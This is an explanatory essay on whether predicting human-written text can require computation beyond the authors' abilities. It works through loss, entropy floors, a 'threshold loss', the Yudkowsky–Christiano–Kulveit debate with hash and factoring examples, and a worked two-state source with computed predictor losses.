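# Does predicting human text require superhuman thinking when the predictor is far from optimal loss?

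## What a text predictor's loss measures, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list, which has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Developers first train the large models behind chat products on next-token prediction, using a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. A model with only this training is called a base model. Chat products get further training, so Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), describes next-token prediction as one stage of training.

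People wrote most of that text, and since 2023 AI safety researchers have argued over whether a program that learns to predict it can therefore become only about as capable as people. Much of the argument is about how well a model would have to predict before it needed abilities that the writers lacked. A model's loss measures how well it predicts.

### Scoring one sentence

Suppose a model reads the sentence "The kettle began to whistle." from left to right. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but its score depends only on the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The score is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 if the probability was 1 and large if the probability was small. The score is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

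| Token | Probability the model gave it | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.97 |
| began | 0.04 | 3.22 | 4.64 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| whistle | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.32 |

The six scores add up to 15.53 nats. The loss is their average, 2.59 nats per token, or 3.73 bits (divide nats by ln 2, about 0.693). In symbols, for a text of $T$ tokens and a model $q$,

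$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A lower loss is better. The formula isn't specific to language, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies it to particle physics. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Here the perplexity is about 13, as if the model were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens each time.

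Doubling the probability of the right token always lowers the loss on that token by exactly one bit. If the model had given "whistle" a probability of 0.5, the average loss would have dropped by a sixth of a bit, since the sentence has six tokens. The average also depends on how the text is split into tokens. A model that split "kettle" in two could have the same total loss of 22.4 bits over seven tokens, which would lower its loss per token to 3.2 bits with no improvement in prediction. Researchers who compare models with different token lists therefore often divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which in English is roughly the number of characters. The example sentence has 28 bytes, so its loss is 0.80 bits per byte.

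### How low the loss can go

Almost half of the total above comes from "kettle". No reader who has seen only the word "The" could know that a kettle was coming, and neither could any machine. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and a short identity separates it from the rest. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the next token $Y$ after a context $X$, and $q$ the model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid X)] \;=\; H(Y\mid X) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)].$$

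The term $H$ is the entropy of the next token, which is the loss of a predictor that assigns exactly the true probabilities. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Suppose that 60% of writers continue "The kettle began to" with "whistle" and 40% with "boil". The entropy is then 0.673 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.693, which is 0.02 above the entropy. A model that gives "whistle" 90% and "boil" 10% correctly ranks "whistle" as more likely, but its average loss is 0.984 because its loss is high whenever the next word is "boil".

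The entropy floor is the value of $H$ over the whole body of text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor with unlimited computation. No predictor can beat it on average. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) illustrates this with an "omniscient" algorithm that knows the process behind the data and still has a loss above zero. The floor depends on the text and on how much context the predictor has. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the entropy of the next token falls as the predictor gets more context, so a predictor with ten pages of context has a lower floor than one with ten words. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that making the model larger does not change the floor.

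The phrase "unlimited computation" is important in that definition. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so in information theory the encrypted message carries as much information as the plain one. Entropy therefore reflects everything the context determines, regardless of how much computation it takes to extract.

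Nobody can measure the entropy floor directly from a body of text, because each context in it appears with only one continuation. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, conclude that one has to ask people how open-ended each sentence is. Their answers are only a partial guide, because they depend on what those people can infer from the sentence, while the floor depends on everything that could be inferred by any means. The other method is to approach the floor with increasingly better models, but Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, call accurate estimates by this method computationally infeasible at present.

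What researchers have in practice is a fitted floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ the number of training tokens. As both grow without limit the last two terms vanish, and what remains is $E$, the fitted floor. Hoffmann and colleagues write that $E$ "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This is an assumption, and Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, had already stated what it takes: an infinitely large transformer (the standard design for language models) would have to be able to model the data exactly.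 If no transformer, however large, learns to break a cipher in training, then on text full of ciphers the loss that transformers approach lies above the entropy floor. The fitted constant is also an extrapolation from models that exist, so it can miss in either direction.

Excess loss is a model's loss minus a floor, so it depends on which floor is used. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a floor of 0.317 nats per byte on recent web text but also refits its results for floors from 0.260 to 0.334. A model with a loss of 0.40 would have an excess loss of 0.14 with the lowest of these floors and about 0.07 with the highest. "Far from optimal" is therefore meaningful only when the floor is specified, since a model could be close to the fitted floor of its family but far above the entropy floor.

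A small excess loss does not imply a small shortfall in ability. Arora and Goyal give the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers have no doubt who "they" are, so a model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats on that question, all of it excess. They estimate that using ten times the parameters and ten times the text roughly halves the excess loss but barely changes the total, because most of the total is entropy that no model can remove. Henighan and colleagues found something similar with images. When they retrained their image predictors to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even where the prediction loss had nearly flattened out.

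### The claim and the reply

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that learning from human text does not limit a model to human-level intelligence. He reasoned that predicting the exact words a person will write is generally harder than writing something equally plausible, so the training task continues to require more intelligence beyond the human level.

Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, replied under the post that he agreed about the limit of perfect prediction. But he wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was "not anywhere near the upper limit", and he thought the difficulty of a task meant little when a model performed it so imperfectly. He thought matching GPT-4's loss was probably much easier than doing human tasks as well as humans do.

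The two positions, as stated, are compatible. Christiano's upper limit is perfect loss, which is the entropy floor, and Yudkowsky did not claim that any model was near it. Neither gives a figure for the loss below which human-level ability is no longer enough.

### What "superhuman" can mean

Part of the trouble is that people in this debate use "superhuman" for at least three different properties.

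A model is a superhuman predictor if it has lower loss than people who attempt the same task. Small models reached this level years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that people were consistently worse at the task than GPT-2-large, which nobody thought was as good as humans at answering questions or writing code. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning, and that the models may have beaten people in the 2022 study because they can store more general knowledge than a person can.

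Superhuman computation here means an inference or calculation inside the predictor that the text's author could not carry out. "Author" covers any person or process that produced the text, including a weather station that logs its readings. Lower loss than people is not evidence of superhuman computation, because a model can beat a human guesser by knowing how often each surname occurs on the web, which takes a large memory but no remarkable reasoning.

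A predictor would be more generally intelligent than the people who wrote the text if it were broadly better at the things they can do. A few feats of superhuman computation do not establish this, just as a pocket calculator's speed at long division does not make it more generally intelligent than people. A worse loss does not show lower intelligence either, because a very intelligent being with no practice at guessing tokens might have a worse loss than GPT-2, as the human participants did.

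### The threshold loss

The figure missing from the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano is the threshold loss: the lowest loss that a predictor can reach with no ability beyond those of the authors. Below it, superhuman computation is necessary. Xu and colleagues supply the mathematics, though they had other uses in mind. They take a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors and define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

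the smallest average loss that members of the family can reach or come arbitrarily close to. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary entropy. If $\mathcal V$ contains only predictors that make no inference beyond the authors' powers, it is the threshold loss. Xu and colleagues prove that widening the family never raises the value, so the threshold can never lie below the entropy floor.

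Superhuman computation is strictly necessary only below some threshold loss, and how far that threshold lies above the entropy floor depends on how often hard text occurs and how hard it is. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is a digit that follows from the context, but only by a calculation no author could do, and that human-level methods suffice for everything else. A predictor that can't do the calculation can do no better than assign each possible digit a probability of 0.1, which gives a loss of 2.30 nats on that token. Averaged over the whole text, this puts the threshold 0.00023 nats per token above the entropy floor.

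The definition leaves open what the permitted family can use. An author may have spent a week on a paragraph or used a computer, and the answer depends on whether the family gets the same time and tools. It also depends on whether stored knowledge counts as a superhuman ability. If it did, a model could qualify just by having read more than any person, so the sensible family has unlimited memory but only the authors' powers of inference. People who play a guessing game on a website have neither that memory nor the practice, so the threshold must be well below their loss, and a model can beat them without coming near it.

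Once a threshold is defined, we can ask separately whether the training objective rewards superhuman computation, whether a given loss requires it, and whether a given model performs it. There is little disagreement that the objective rewards it. Any computation that improves the probabilities somewhere in the training text lowers the loss, whether or not a human could do it. In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he was arguing against the claim that a system which learns to imitate human text has no use for abilities humans lack. Jan Kulveit, one of his sharpest critics there, agreed with him on this but objected that comparing the difficulty of two tasks makes no sense until one states how well each must be done.

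A loss requires superhuman computation if it is below the threshold. The fitted floor estimates the loss that a family of models would approach with unlimited size and data. If that floor is above the threshold, no model in the family will need superhuman computation to reach its loss, however far the family is scaled up. If the floor is below the threshold, models in the family will eventually need it as they are scaled up, and the remaining question is when.

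Because the loss is an average, it cannot establish whether a model has learned a particular superhuman computation. A model that had learned the calculation in the digit example but still made mistakes with pronouns would have a loss far above the threshold. Conversely, training can fail to find a computation that would lower the loss, because the model is too small or has too few examples. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defended the post but granted Kulveit's point that one can infer little from the minimum of a loss function about the loss a particular system can reach. Scott Alexander makes a similar distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that at the level where a language model is a predictor of tokens, a human is a predictor of sense data, and that this description leaves open how either of them thinks.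 Arora and Goyal mention that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on language tasks. Finding out which computations a model performs requires testing it on them directly or examining its internals.

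## The argument from hard-to-predict text, and the replies to it

Yudkowsky supported his claim with examples of text that is easier to write than to predict. The examples differ in why the text is hard to predict and in how much a model could gain by overcoming that difficulty.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky supposed that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Writing the entry "8633, 89, 97" takes one multiplication. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 to know that 89 comes next. It can then get 97 by division. A patient person can factor 8633, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way to factor their product on an ordinary computer, even though multiplying them is still quick. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT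 obviously wouldn't manage this for primes of any real size, and he used the list only to illustrate the principle that text can be harder to predict than to write.

Yudkowsky made the same point with a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that looks random. A computer can calculate a hash in microseconds, but for a well-designed function the only known way to recover the text is to guess texts and hash each one until one matches. Yudkowsky used the list to compare next-token prediction with training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A GAN could produce convincing entries by making up a text, hashing it and writing the hash down first, whereas a next-token predictor has to recover a text that somebody else made up. Christiano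 pointed out that if the GAN is given the beginning of a passage and has to continue it convincingly, it also has to find the text that matches the hash. He thought the GAN's task was then even harder than next-token prediction.

In both lists, the author computes in one direction and writes in the other. Tom Shlomi, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that ordinary writers often do this too when they state an outcome before the details that led to it. His extreme case is a text that lists the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs. A good enough predictor of that text could work out which inputs produce a given output, making it an NP-oracle, a device that immediately solves any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Shlomi was almost certain that a future GPT-9 would not be one, but he attributed this to the limits of training and architecture, not to the loss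 function.

In these lists, if the smaller prime always comes first, 8633 determines the rest of the entry, so the entropy floor there is zero and a model's whole loss comes from computation it can't do. Yudkowsky's next examples are the results section of a scientific paper and a news story about what happened on a particular day. He quoted a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. A commenter on a related post, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, argued that if people could predict results sections, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiments. But some of the information the predictor lacks here may not be in the text. If the methods section leaves several results possible, part of the loss is entropy, and nobody knows how large that part is.

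People also make mistakes when they write, and a model lowers its loss by predicting them. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors and can act them out without being as error-prone herself. Kulveit replied that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it, which takes no more than the writer's own abilities. He thought a mind able to predict random errors would be much like one able to predict lottery numbers.

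People spent hours or days writing much of the text on the internet, while GPT-4 predicts each token with a fixed number of computing steps, one per layer of its network (Yudkowsky guessed 200 "or however many layers it's got"). A person can write a rap battle in an hour, and a model that could work out the next line on the fly would have a lower loss. Kulveit objected that people improvise rap battles too. The example is about speed, so whether it shows a superhuman ability depends on whether the human-level predictor in the comparison also gets an hour.

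In Yudkowsky's last example, which he thought might be the simplest, someone is told to make up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." A mind hears the first three words, perhaps after reading the speaker's entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word is 1.61 nats, compared with 9.9 for a reader who thinks any of 20,000 pronounceable inventions equally likely. Yudkowsky said that GPTs were not at the level of this mind, which has to work out who is speaking and what they are thinking, while the speaker only has to say something. He also used the example to argue against describing a language model as a general simulator of humans with a weaker part that chooses which human to simulate, because he thought the choosing was harder. Christiano agreed that this is probably a poor description of how GPT thinks, but believed that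 a lot of its ability does come from copying human thought processes.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which predates Yudkowsky's post, gives an example of text that humans put online but didn't produce. Suppose the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. A model that predicts the moves well has to know chess at Stockfish's level. The post recommends imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet and that humans are only the part of it that touches the keyboard. The example refutes a cap at human ability, but the model still makes no inference that Stockfish, the author of the text, couldn't make.

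### Mars and a blood test

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later gave an example closer to ordinary science in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that has read only texts produced up to 1601 and has to predict the journal of Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer who spent years recording the planets' positions. Brahe never found the laws behind his figures, but Johannes Kepler used the figures to discover that the planets move in ellipses. An AI that predicts the position of Mars more accurately has a lower loss on the journal, so training would strengthen whatever parts of it correctly predicted when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards, whether or not Brahe could have predicted this.

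The loss on such a journal falls gradually. If the AI's typical error in predicting Mars's position halves, the probability it gives to the right entry roughly doubles, which lowers the loss by about 0.69 nats for every position Brahe recorded. The loss keeps falling until only Brahe's own measurement errors are left.

It is less clear how much of the reduction in loss requires superhuman ability. Ptolemy and Copernicus had published models of the planets long before 1601, and both predict that Mars sometimes appears to reverse direction. An AI could get a good part of the reduction from methods it had read about, and would have to go beyond every author only for the remaining precision. Even then, it might not need Kepler's ellipses, because a flexible formula fitted to enough past positions can predict well without being the right law. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that training on human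 text is enough in principle. They wrote that modern language models look "not quite there yet", and noted that models trained on orbits had failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other example, in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* from If Anyone Builds It, is a medical report. A patient becomes confused and develops tremors on the third day in hospital, and the report continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The AI gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal". Its loss is 1.61 nats, and training slightly weakens everything inside it that favoured "elevated". The doctor who wrote the report only had to copy down the laboratory's measurement, but the AI had to guess it. They say that after enough training of this kind, the AI makes some diagnoses better than most doctors do.

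One surprise like this doesn't show that the AI's medical knowledge was poor. If 70% of such patients have elevated ammonia, its probabilities were correct and deeper understanding would not lower its average loss. It could do better only if the earlier text contains clues it missed, and finding them would take superhuman ability only if doctors would miss them too. The paper adds that none of this shows that language models in particular will learn enough to automate science.

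### Difficulty for a predictor far from the limit

Christiano accepted the argument for a perfect predictor but denied that it showed much about GPT-4. When another commenter asked why a task's difficulty should stop mattering because the model is far from mastering it, he gave the example of a rock paper scissors game in which one player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Playing perfectly requires breaking the cipher, so in a sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But suppose that a program trained on this game wins 33% of the time, which is no better than random play. It would be strange to describe the program as performing a task harder than Fermat's last theorem.

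The same game can be scored as prediction. A program that gives each move equal probability has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and a program that breaks the cipher has a loss of zero. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, a program that predicts these frequencies has a loss of 1.04. A program can therefore improve its predictions without learning anything about codes, even though perfect prediction requires breaking the cipher.

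The analogy fits hashes and long primes, where a model that can't do the whole computation hardly lowers its loss by doing part of it. It fits Brahe's journal badly, because a slightly better idea of how planets move gives a slightly lower loss at any stage. The text GPT-4 learned from includes both kinds and much else, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky estimated the proportions.

Christiano also doubted Yudkowsky's claim that it is a mathematical truth that GPTs train on a harder task than being an actual human. He argued that if humans are also optimising something, such as genetic fitness, then nearly perfect fitness is probably harder to reach than a nearly perfect loss. A fair comparison would judge both humans and GPTs by perfect performance, or both by actual performance.

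Christiano was more interested in whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or thinks by predicting what a person would write. The loss function does not settle this. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of the words of a human reasoning step by step about the same question. If the second method gives better answers, then a significant part of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps copied from people, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when people take them. He expected each method to be better in some respects. Direct prediction draws on tacit knowledge of news stories that humans lack, but he thought the copied steps were the better way to use a model for most economically valuable work.

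This matters for the threshold loss because a model that reasons mostly with copied steps can be very useful at a loss that requires no superhuman computation. In that case, we can't infer from its usefulness whether it has passed the threshold. Christiano thought that a model near the limit would not need to copy human steps, except for a tiny amount of extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so he called the matter an empirical question.

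### What a limited predictor would learn

Kulveit gave a reason why models would not learn to make the hardest predictions even as they improved. Any real predictor has limited parameters and limited computation for each token, so what it learns depends on where these reduce its prediction error most. He called this a problem of cognitive economy.

He applied it to Yudkowsky's simplest example. A mind that could give "mongo" a probability of 20% would need so much data and such abundant computation that he placed it "way beyond superintelligence, in the realm of philosophical experiments". A merely very intelligent mind would recognise that it was reading random words and use its capacity on something else. He wrote that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what would lower its loss. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers because success would pay extremely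 well, but we learn little about human abilities from that payoff.

Kulveit also argued that being human is a prediction task without an upper limit. Brains work partly to minimise their error in predicting sensory input, and predicting every light-sensitive cell in a retina perfectly is as hard, in the limit, as predicting the internet perfectly. He mentioned a friend who had analysed the collision data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, and whose brain therefore had to contain a model that predicted the combined output of a huge number of particle collisions. On this view, people and GPTs differ in their data, their architecture and the limits they work within. Their failures at each other's tasks don't show which is more capable, just as a phone isn't more capable than a person because it can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't.

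A commenter called jbash objected more bluntly. jbash saw no reason to think that existing architectures could ever come close to predicting that well, especially at a realistic size and with a realistic amount of training text. Describing how powerful a GPT would be at an implausible accuracy, jbash argued, doesn't show whether it is dangerous at a plausible one, and it was up to Yudkowsky to show that the accuracy was plausible. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky hadn't predicted perfect accuracy, that a system can be dangerous without reversing hashes, and that nobody knows whether current methods can reach the relevant level. jbash's criticism doesn't refute the post itself, since an argument about the limit doesn't need the limit to be reachable. It is a good criticism of anyone who uses the post to draw conclusions about an actual model.

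One commenter suspected that a model would memorise passages that are too hard to work out, because many passages appear more than once in training, and that it would gain more from improving on the large amount of easier text. Memorising a list of primes lowers the loss on that list, but it doesn't help predict a new one.

### The minimum or the slope

Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He agreed that it would be false to call the training task harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both had to be done perfectly, but said the post hadn't claimed this. Some people did hold the view he was attacking. One reader reported talking to skilled Google engineers who believed that even huge networks must stop at human-level intelligence because the internet is human-level, and who dropped the idea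 when they heard the hash example.

The dispute reopened when LessWrong users reassessed posts from 2023 in the site's annual review. One reviewer accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. The reviewer argued that his title, which calls GPTs predictors and not imitators, is a claim about what trained models are like, while his examples show only that the training task is a prediction task. The reviewer saw the same shift from "harder than being a human" to "being a human is not enough". The reviewer preferred *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which makes only the modest claim, and considered the whole question academic by 2024 because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback. That is a fair point about finished products, but the question of what next-token prediction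 alone can produce still applies to every base model.

Another reviewer thought Kulveit had wrongly focused on the minimum of the loss function, the loss of a perfect predictor, when Yudkowsky was talking about its slope at roughly human ability. On this reading, a model as capable as the people it predicts can still lower its loss by becoming more capable, so training continues to push it that way. Kulveit answered that he had never denied this, and that he objected to one step in the reasoning, the comparison of difficulty. Another participant took the disputed sentence to mean that the task is harder than doing it only as well as a human does, and added that this is true of practically all tasks, including calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had intended this reading.

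On that reading the claim is correct but rather weak. If it also holds for digits of pi, we can't use it to determine the loss at which a text predictor would need to outdo the people who wrote the text. The slope is also taken at human ability, a point that no language model passes through, because models become much better than people at some parts of the task while they are still worse at others. What a model learns next depends on which improvements are available given its current abilities.

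### What the hard tokens are worth

A model's loss can be divided into three parts,

$$L = H + e + s,$$

where $H$ is the entropy floor, $e$ is the excess loss from inferences that the authors could have made and the model doesn't, and $s$ is the excess loss from inferences that no author could have made. A superhuman computation that improves any prediction lowers $s$, and so $L$, whatever the value of $e$, which is why training rewards it at every loss. But a model with no superhuman abilities can reduce $e$ to zero, so the threshold loss is $H + s_0$, where $s_0$ is the value of $s$ for such a model. At any loss above it there could be two models with the same score, one with some superhuman abilities and more ordinary mistakes, the other with none and fewer mistakes. A reward at every loss is therefore not a requirement at any given loss, unless that loss is below the threshold.

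To put a figure on $s_0$, suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a hash or a factoring problem, and that a model without the answer has a loss of 8 nats on it, as if it were choosing among about 3,000 equally likely tokens. Solving every one of these problems would save

$$\frac{8}{100{,}000} = 0.00008 \text{ nats per token.}$$

If the model's excess loss over the entropy floor were 0.1 nats per token, hashes and products to be factored would account for less than a thousandth of it. A machine that could reverse every hash and factor every product on the internet would break much of the world's cryptography, but its average loss would be barely lower.

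The loss also doesn't depend on how hard a token is to work out. The answer causes a loss of 8 nats whether it would take a second or a billion years to find, so solving the problem can reduce the loss by at most 8 nats, however hard the problem is. A commenter called Ward A made a related point with the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Readers care whether a model knows the country, but the loss gives just as much weight to predicting "rainy" and "capital".

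A model may learn something even if doing so reduces its loss very little. Large models have learned a great many facts that each save far less than 0.00008 nats per token, but a fact takes up little capacity and can be learned from a few mentions. No efficient method is known for reversing a good hash, and a nearly correct answer doesn't reduce the loss, so training gets no signal from partial progress. For regularities like the motion of Mars, by contrast, the calculation is short once found, and each improvement along the way reduces the loss.

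Planetary journals are rare on the web, but there is plenty of text about illnesses, prices, weather, machines and matches in which people record outcomes they couldn't have predicted themselves. The table uses invented figures for three abilities to show how such savings might add up.

| Ability that no author has | How often it helps | Average saving when it helps (nats) | Saving per token (nats) |
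|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing hashes and factoring long products | 1 token in 100,000 | 8 | 0.00008 |
| Forecasting recorded outcomes better than any author could | 1 token in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Inferring a writer's habits and slips from clues no human would notice | 1 token in 50 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

If these were the only superhuman abilities that helped, the threshold loss would be 0.00158 nats above the entropy floor. A model with an excess loss of 0.0012 would need at least one of them, but either better forecasting or better inference about writers would be enough alone. An ability that saves $s$ nats per token is necessary only for losses less than $s$ above the floor, because a model with every other ability can reach a loss of $s$ above the floor. In the table, reversing hashes is necessary only for losses less than 0.00008 nats above the floor.

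An ability can be worth learning long before it is necessary. A model with an excess loss of 0.1 still makes many ordinary mistakes, but if correcting them takes more capacity than forecasting outcomes slightly better than doctors or astronomers do, the model may learn the forecasting first. This part of Yudkowsky's argument still holds despite the objection about loss. Each superhuman ability has its own loss at which it becomes worth learning, which depends on how common the relevant text is, how much the ability reduces loss and how hard it is to learn in training. So there may be no single point at which models start to surpass the people who wrote the text, even though the threshold loss is a single number.

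A model should first acquire the abilities that are easiest for a machine. In a LessWrong exchange with habryka in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu asked whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output successfully mirrored human output. habryka predicted that it would develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, such as memorising more facts and predicting the next token better than anyone alive, and writing code much faster. These come from memory, practice and speed, so a model can have all of them at a loss far above the threshold.

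### The argument in 2026

Scott Alexander's piece in Astral Codex Ten answers people who say that a machine trained to predict tokens can't really think. He mainly compares next-token prediction to evolution, which optimised humans for survival and reproduction without making them think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. He cites work at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks, which found that the model represents features of the task as helices in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to compare quantities. Line breaks are common and counting characters takes little compute, so this is the sort of computation that Kulveit's economy would favour. Alexander doesn't discuss how low a model's loss must be before it surpasses the people who wrote the text, so he doesn't answer Christiano's objection. His comparison of the brain with a language model is also closer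 to Kulveit's position than to the claim that the model's task is harder.

Daniel Reeves restated Yudkowsky's argument more directly in AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published in the summer of 2026. He adapts an example he credits to Yudkowsky and Soares, in which doctors write up patients with a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever, and the doctor writes this down as it happens. A model has to predict the fever. Reeves says that a weak model guesses it because "cough" and "fever" often appear together, but that as models become more accurate, "at some point" the network contains a theory of the disease. He concludes that there is no clear ceiling on how smart a language model could get, and adds that he isn't claiming they are smarter than humans.

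If such a theory of one disease raises the probability of "fever" from 0.5 to 0.8, it lowers the loss on that word by 0.47 nats. If predictions of this kind make up one token in ten million, the average loss falls by about 0.00000005 nats per token. A general ability to form theories from scattered case histories could reduce the loss far more, because it would apply to many diseases and to much besides medicine. How much more depends on how often such cases occur in the training text. A theory also isn't always necessary, since a model trained on enough of the reports can learn that bat farmers with a cough tend to develop a fever, even if it hasn't learned why.

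Reeves writes "at some point" without giving a figure for the loss. As evidence of progress, he reports that Llama, an older model from Meta, gave three as the number of faces on each half of a cube cut in two, whereas modern models get the answer right. Most of the people whose writing these models were trained on could have answered that question.

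## Mathematical results on how much computation a given loss requires

Nobody can calculate the threshold loss for human text, so the savings in the table of hard tokens are invented. For an artificial source that follows a few simple rules, we can calculate both the entropy floor and the loss of a predictor with a given amount of memory. Such sources show how much harder prediction can be than writing, and how much of the extra difficulty a predictor can avoid by accepting a slightly higher loss.

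### A two-state author

An author with two internal states, A and B, could write an endless string of 0s and 1s as follows. In state A it always writes 1, then either stays in A or moves to B, with probability 1/2 each. In state B it either writes 1 and stays in B, or writes 0 and returns to A, again with probability 1/2 each. A typical stretch is 11011110101110. To write the string, the author needs a coin and a record of its current state.

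The predictor sees the string but not the states. Just after a 0 the author must be in A, so the next symbol is certain to be 1. Now suppose that $n$ ones have followed the last 0. The author may still be in A, which takes $n$ coin tosses that all come up "stay" and has probability $1/2^n$. Or it moved to B while writing one of those $n$ ones and has stayed there since. The move could have come at any of $n$ moments, and each of these histories also has probability $1/2^n$. So B is $n$ times as likely as A, which gives B a probability of $n/(n+1)$. Since the author writes 0 half the time when it is in B,

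$$P(0 \mid n \text{ ones since the last } 0) = \frac{n}{2(n+1)}.$$

The values are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. No two are equal, so a perfect predictor has to keep an exact count of the ones, however long the run. It therefore needs infinitely many states, although the author has only two.

To find the loss we need to know how often each count occurs. The chance that a run reaches at least $n$ ones is the sum of the histories above, $(n+1)/2^n$. Added up over all $n$, these chances come to 4, which is the average distance from one 0 to the next. So at a random point in the string the count is $n$ with probability $(n+1)/2^{n+2}$, and the entropy floor is

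$$h=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{n+1}{2^{\,n+2}}\;H_b\!\left(\frac{n}{2(n+1)}\right)\approx 0.678 \text{ bits per symbol},$$

where $H_b(x)$ is the entropy in bits of an event with probability $x$.

A predictor with no memory does best by giving 0 a probability of 1/4 every time, because a quarter of all symbols are 0s. Its loss is $H_b(1/4)$, or 0.811 bits. A predictor with two memory states can store whether the last symbol was a 0. If it was, the predictor can predict the next symbol with no loss. If it wasn't, which happens three quarters of the time, the chance of a 0 is 1/3, so the average loss is $\tfrac34 H_b(1/3)$, or 0.689 bits. A third state can distinguish a single 1 from a longer run, and each further state lets the predictor count one more 1.

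| Memory states | What the predictor stores | Loss (bits per symbol) | Excess over the entropy floor | Share of the learnable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0.8113 | 0.1334 | 0% |
| 2 | whether the last symbol was 0 | 0.6887 | 0.0109 | 92% |
| 3 | the count, up to 2 | 0.6800 | 0.0022 | 98.4% |
| 4 | the count, up to 3 | 0.6784 | 0.0006 | 99.6% |
| 5 | the count, up to 4 | 0.6780 | 0.0002 | 99.9% |
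| unlimited | the exact count | 0.6779 | 0 | 100% |

A predictor with unlimited memory gains 0.133 bits over one with no memory. A predictor with two states, as many as the author has, gets about 92% of that gain.

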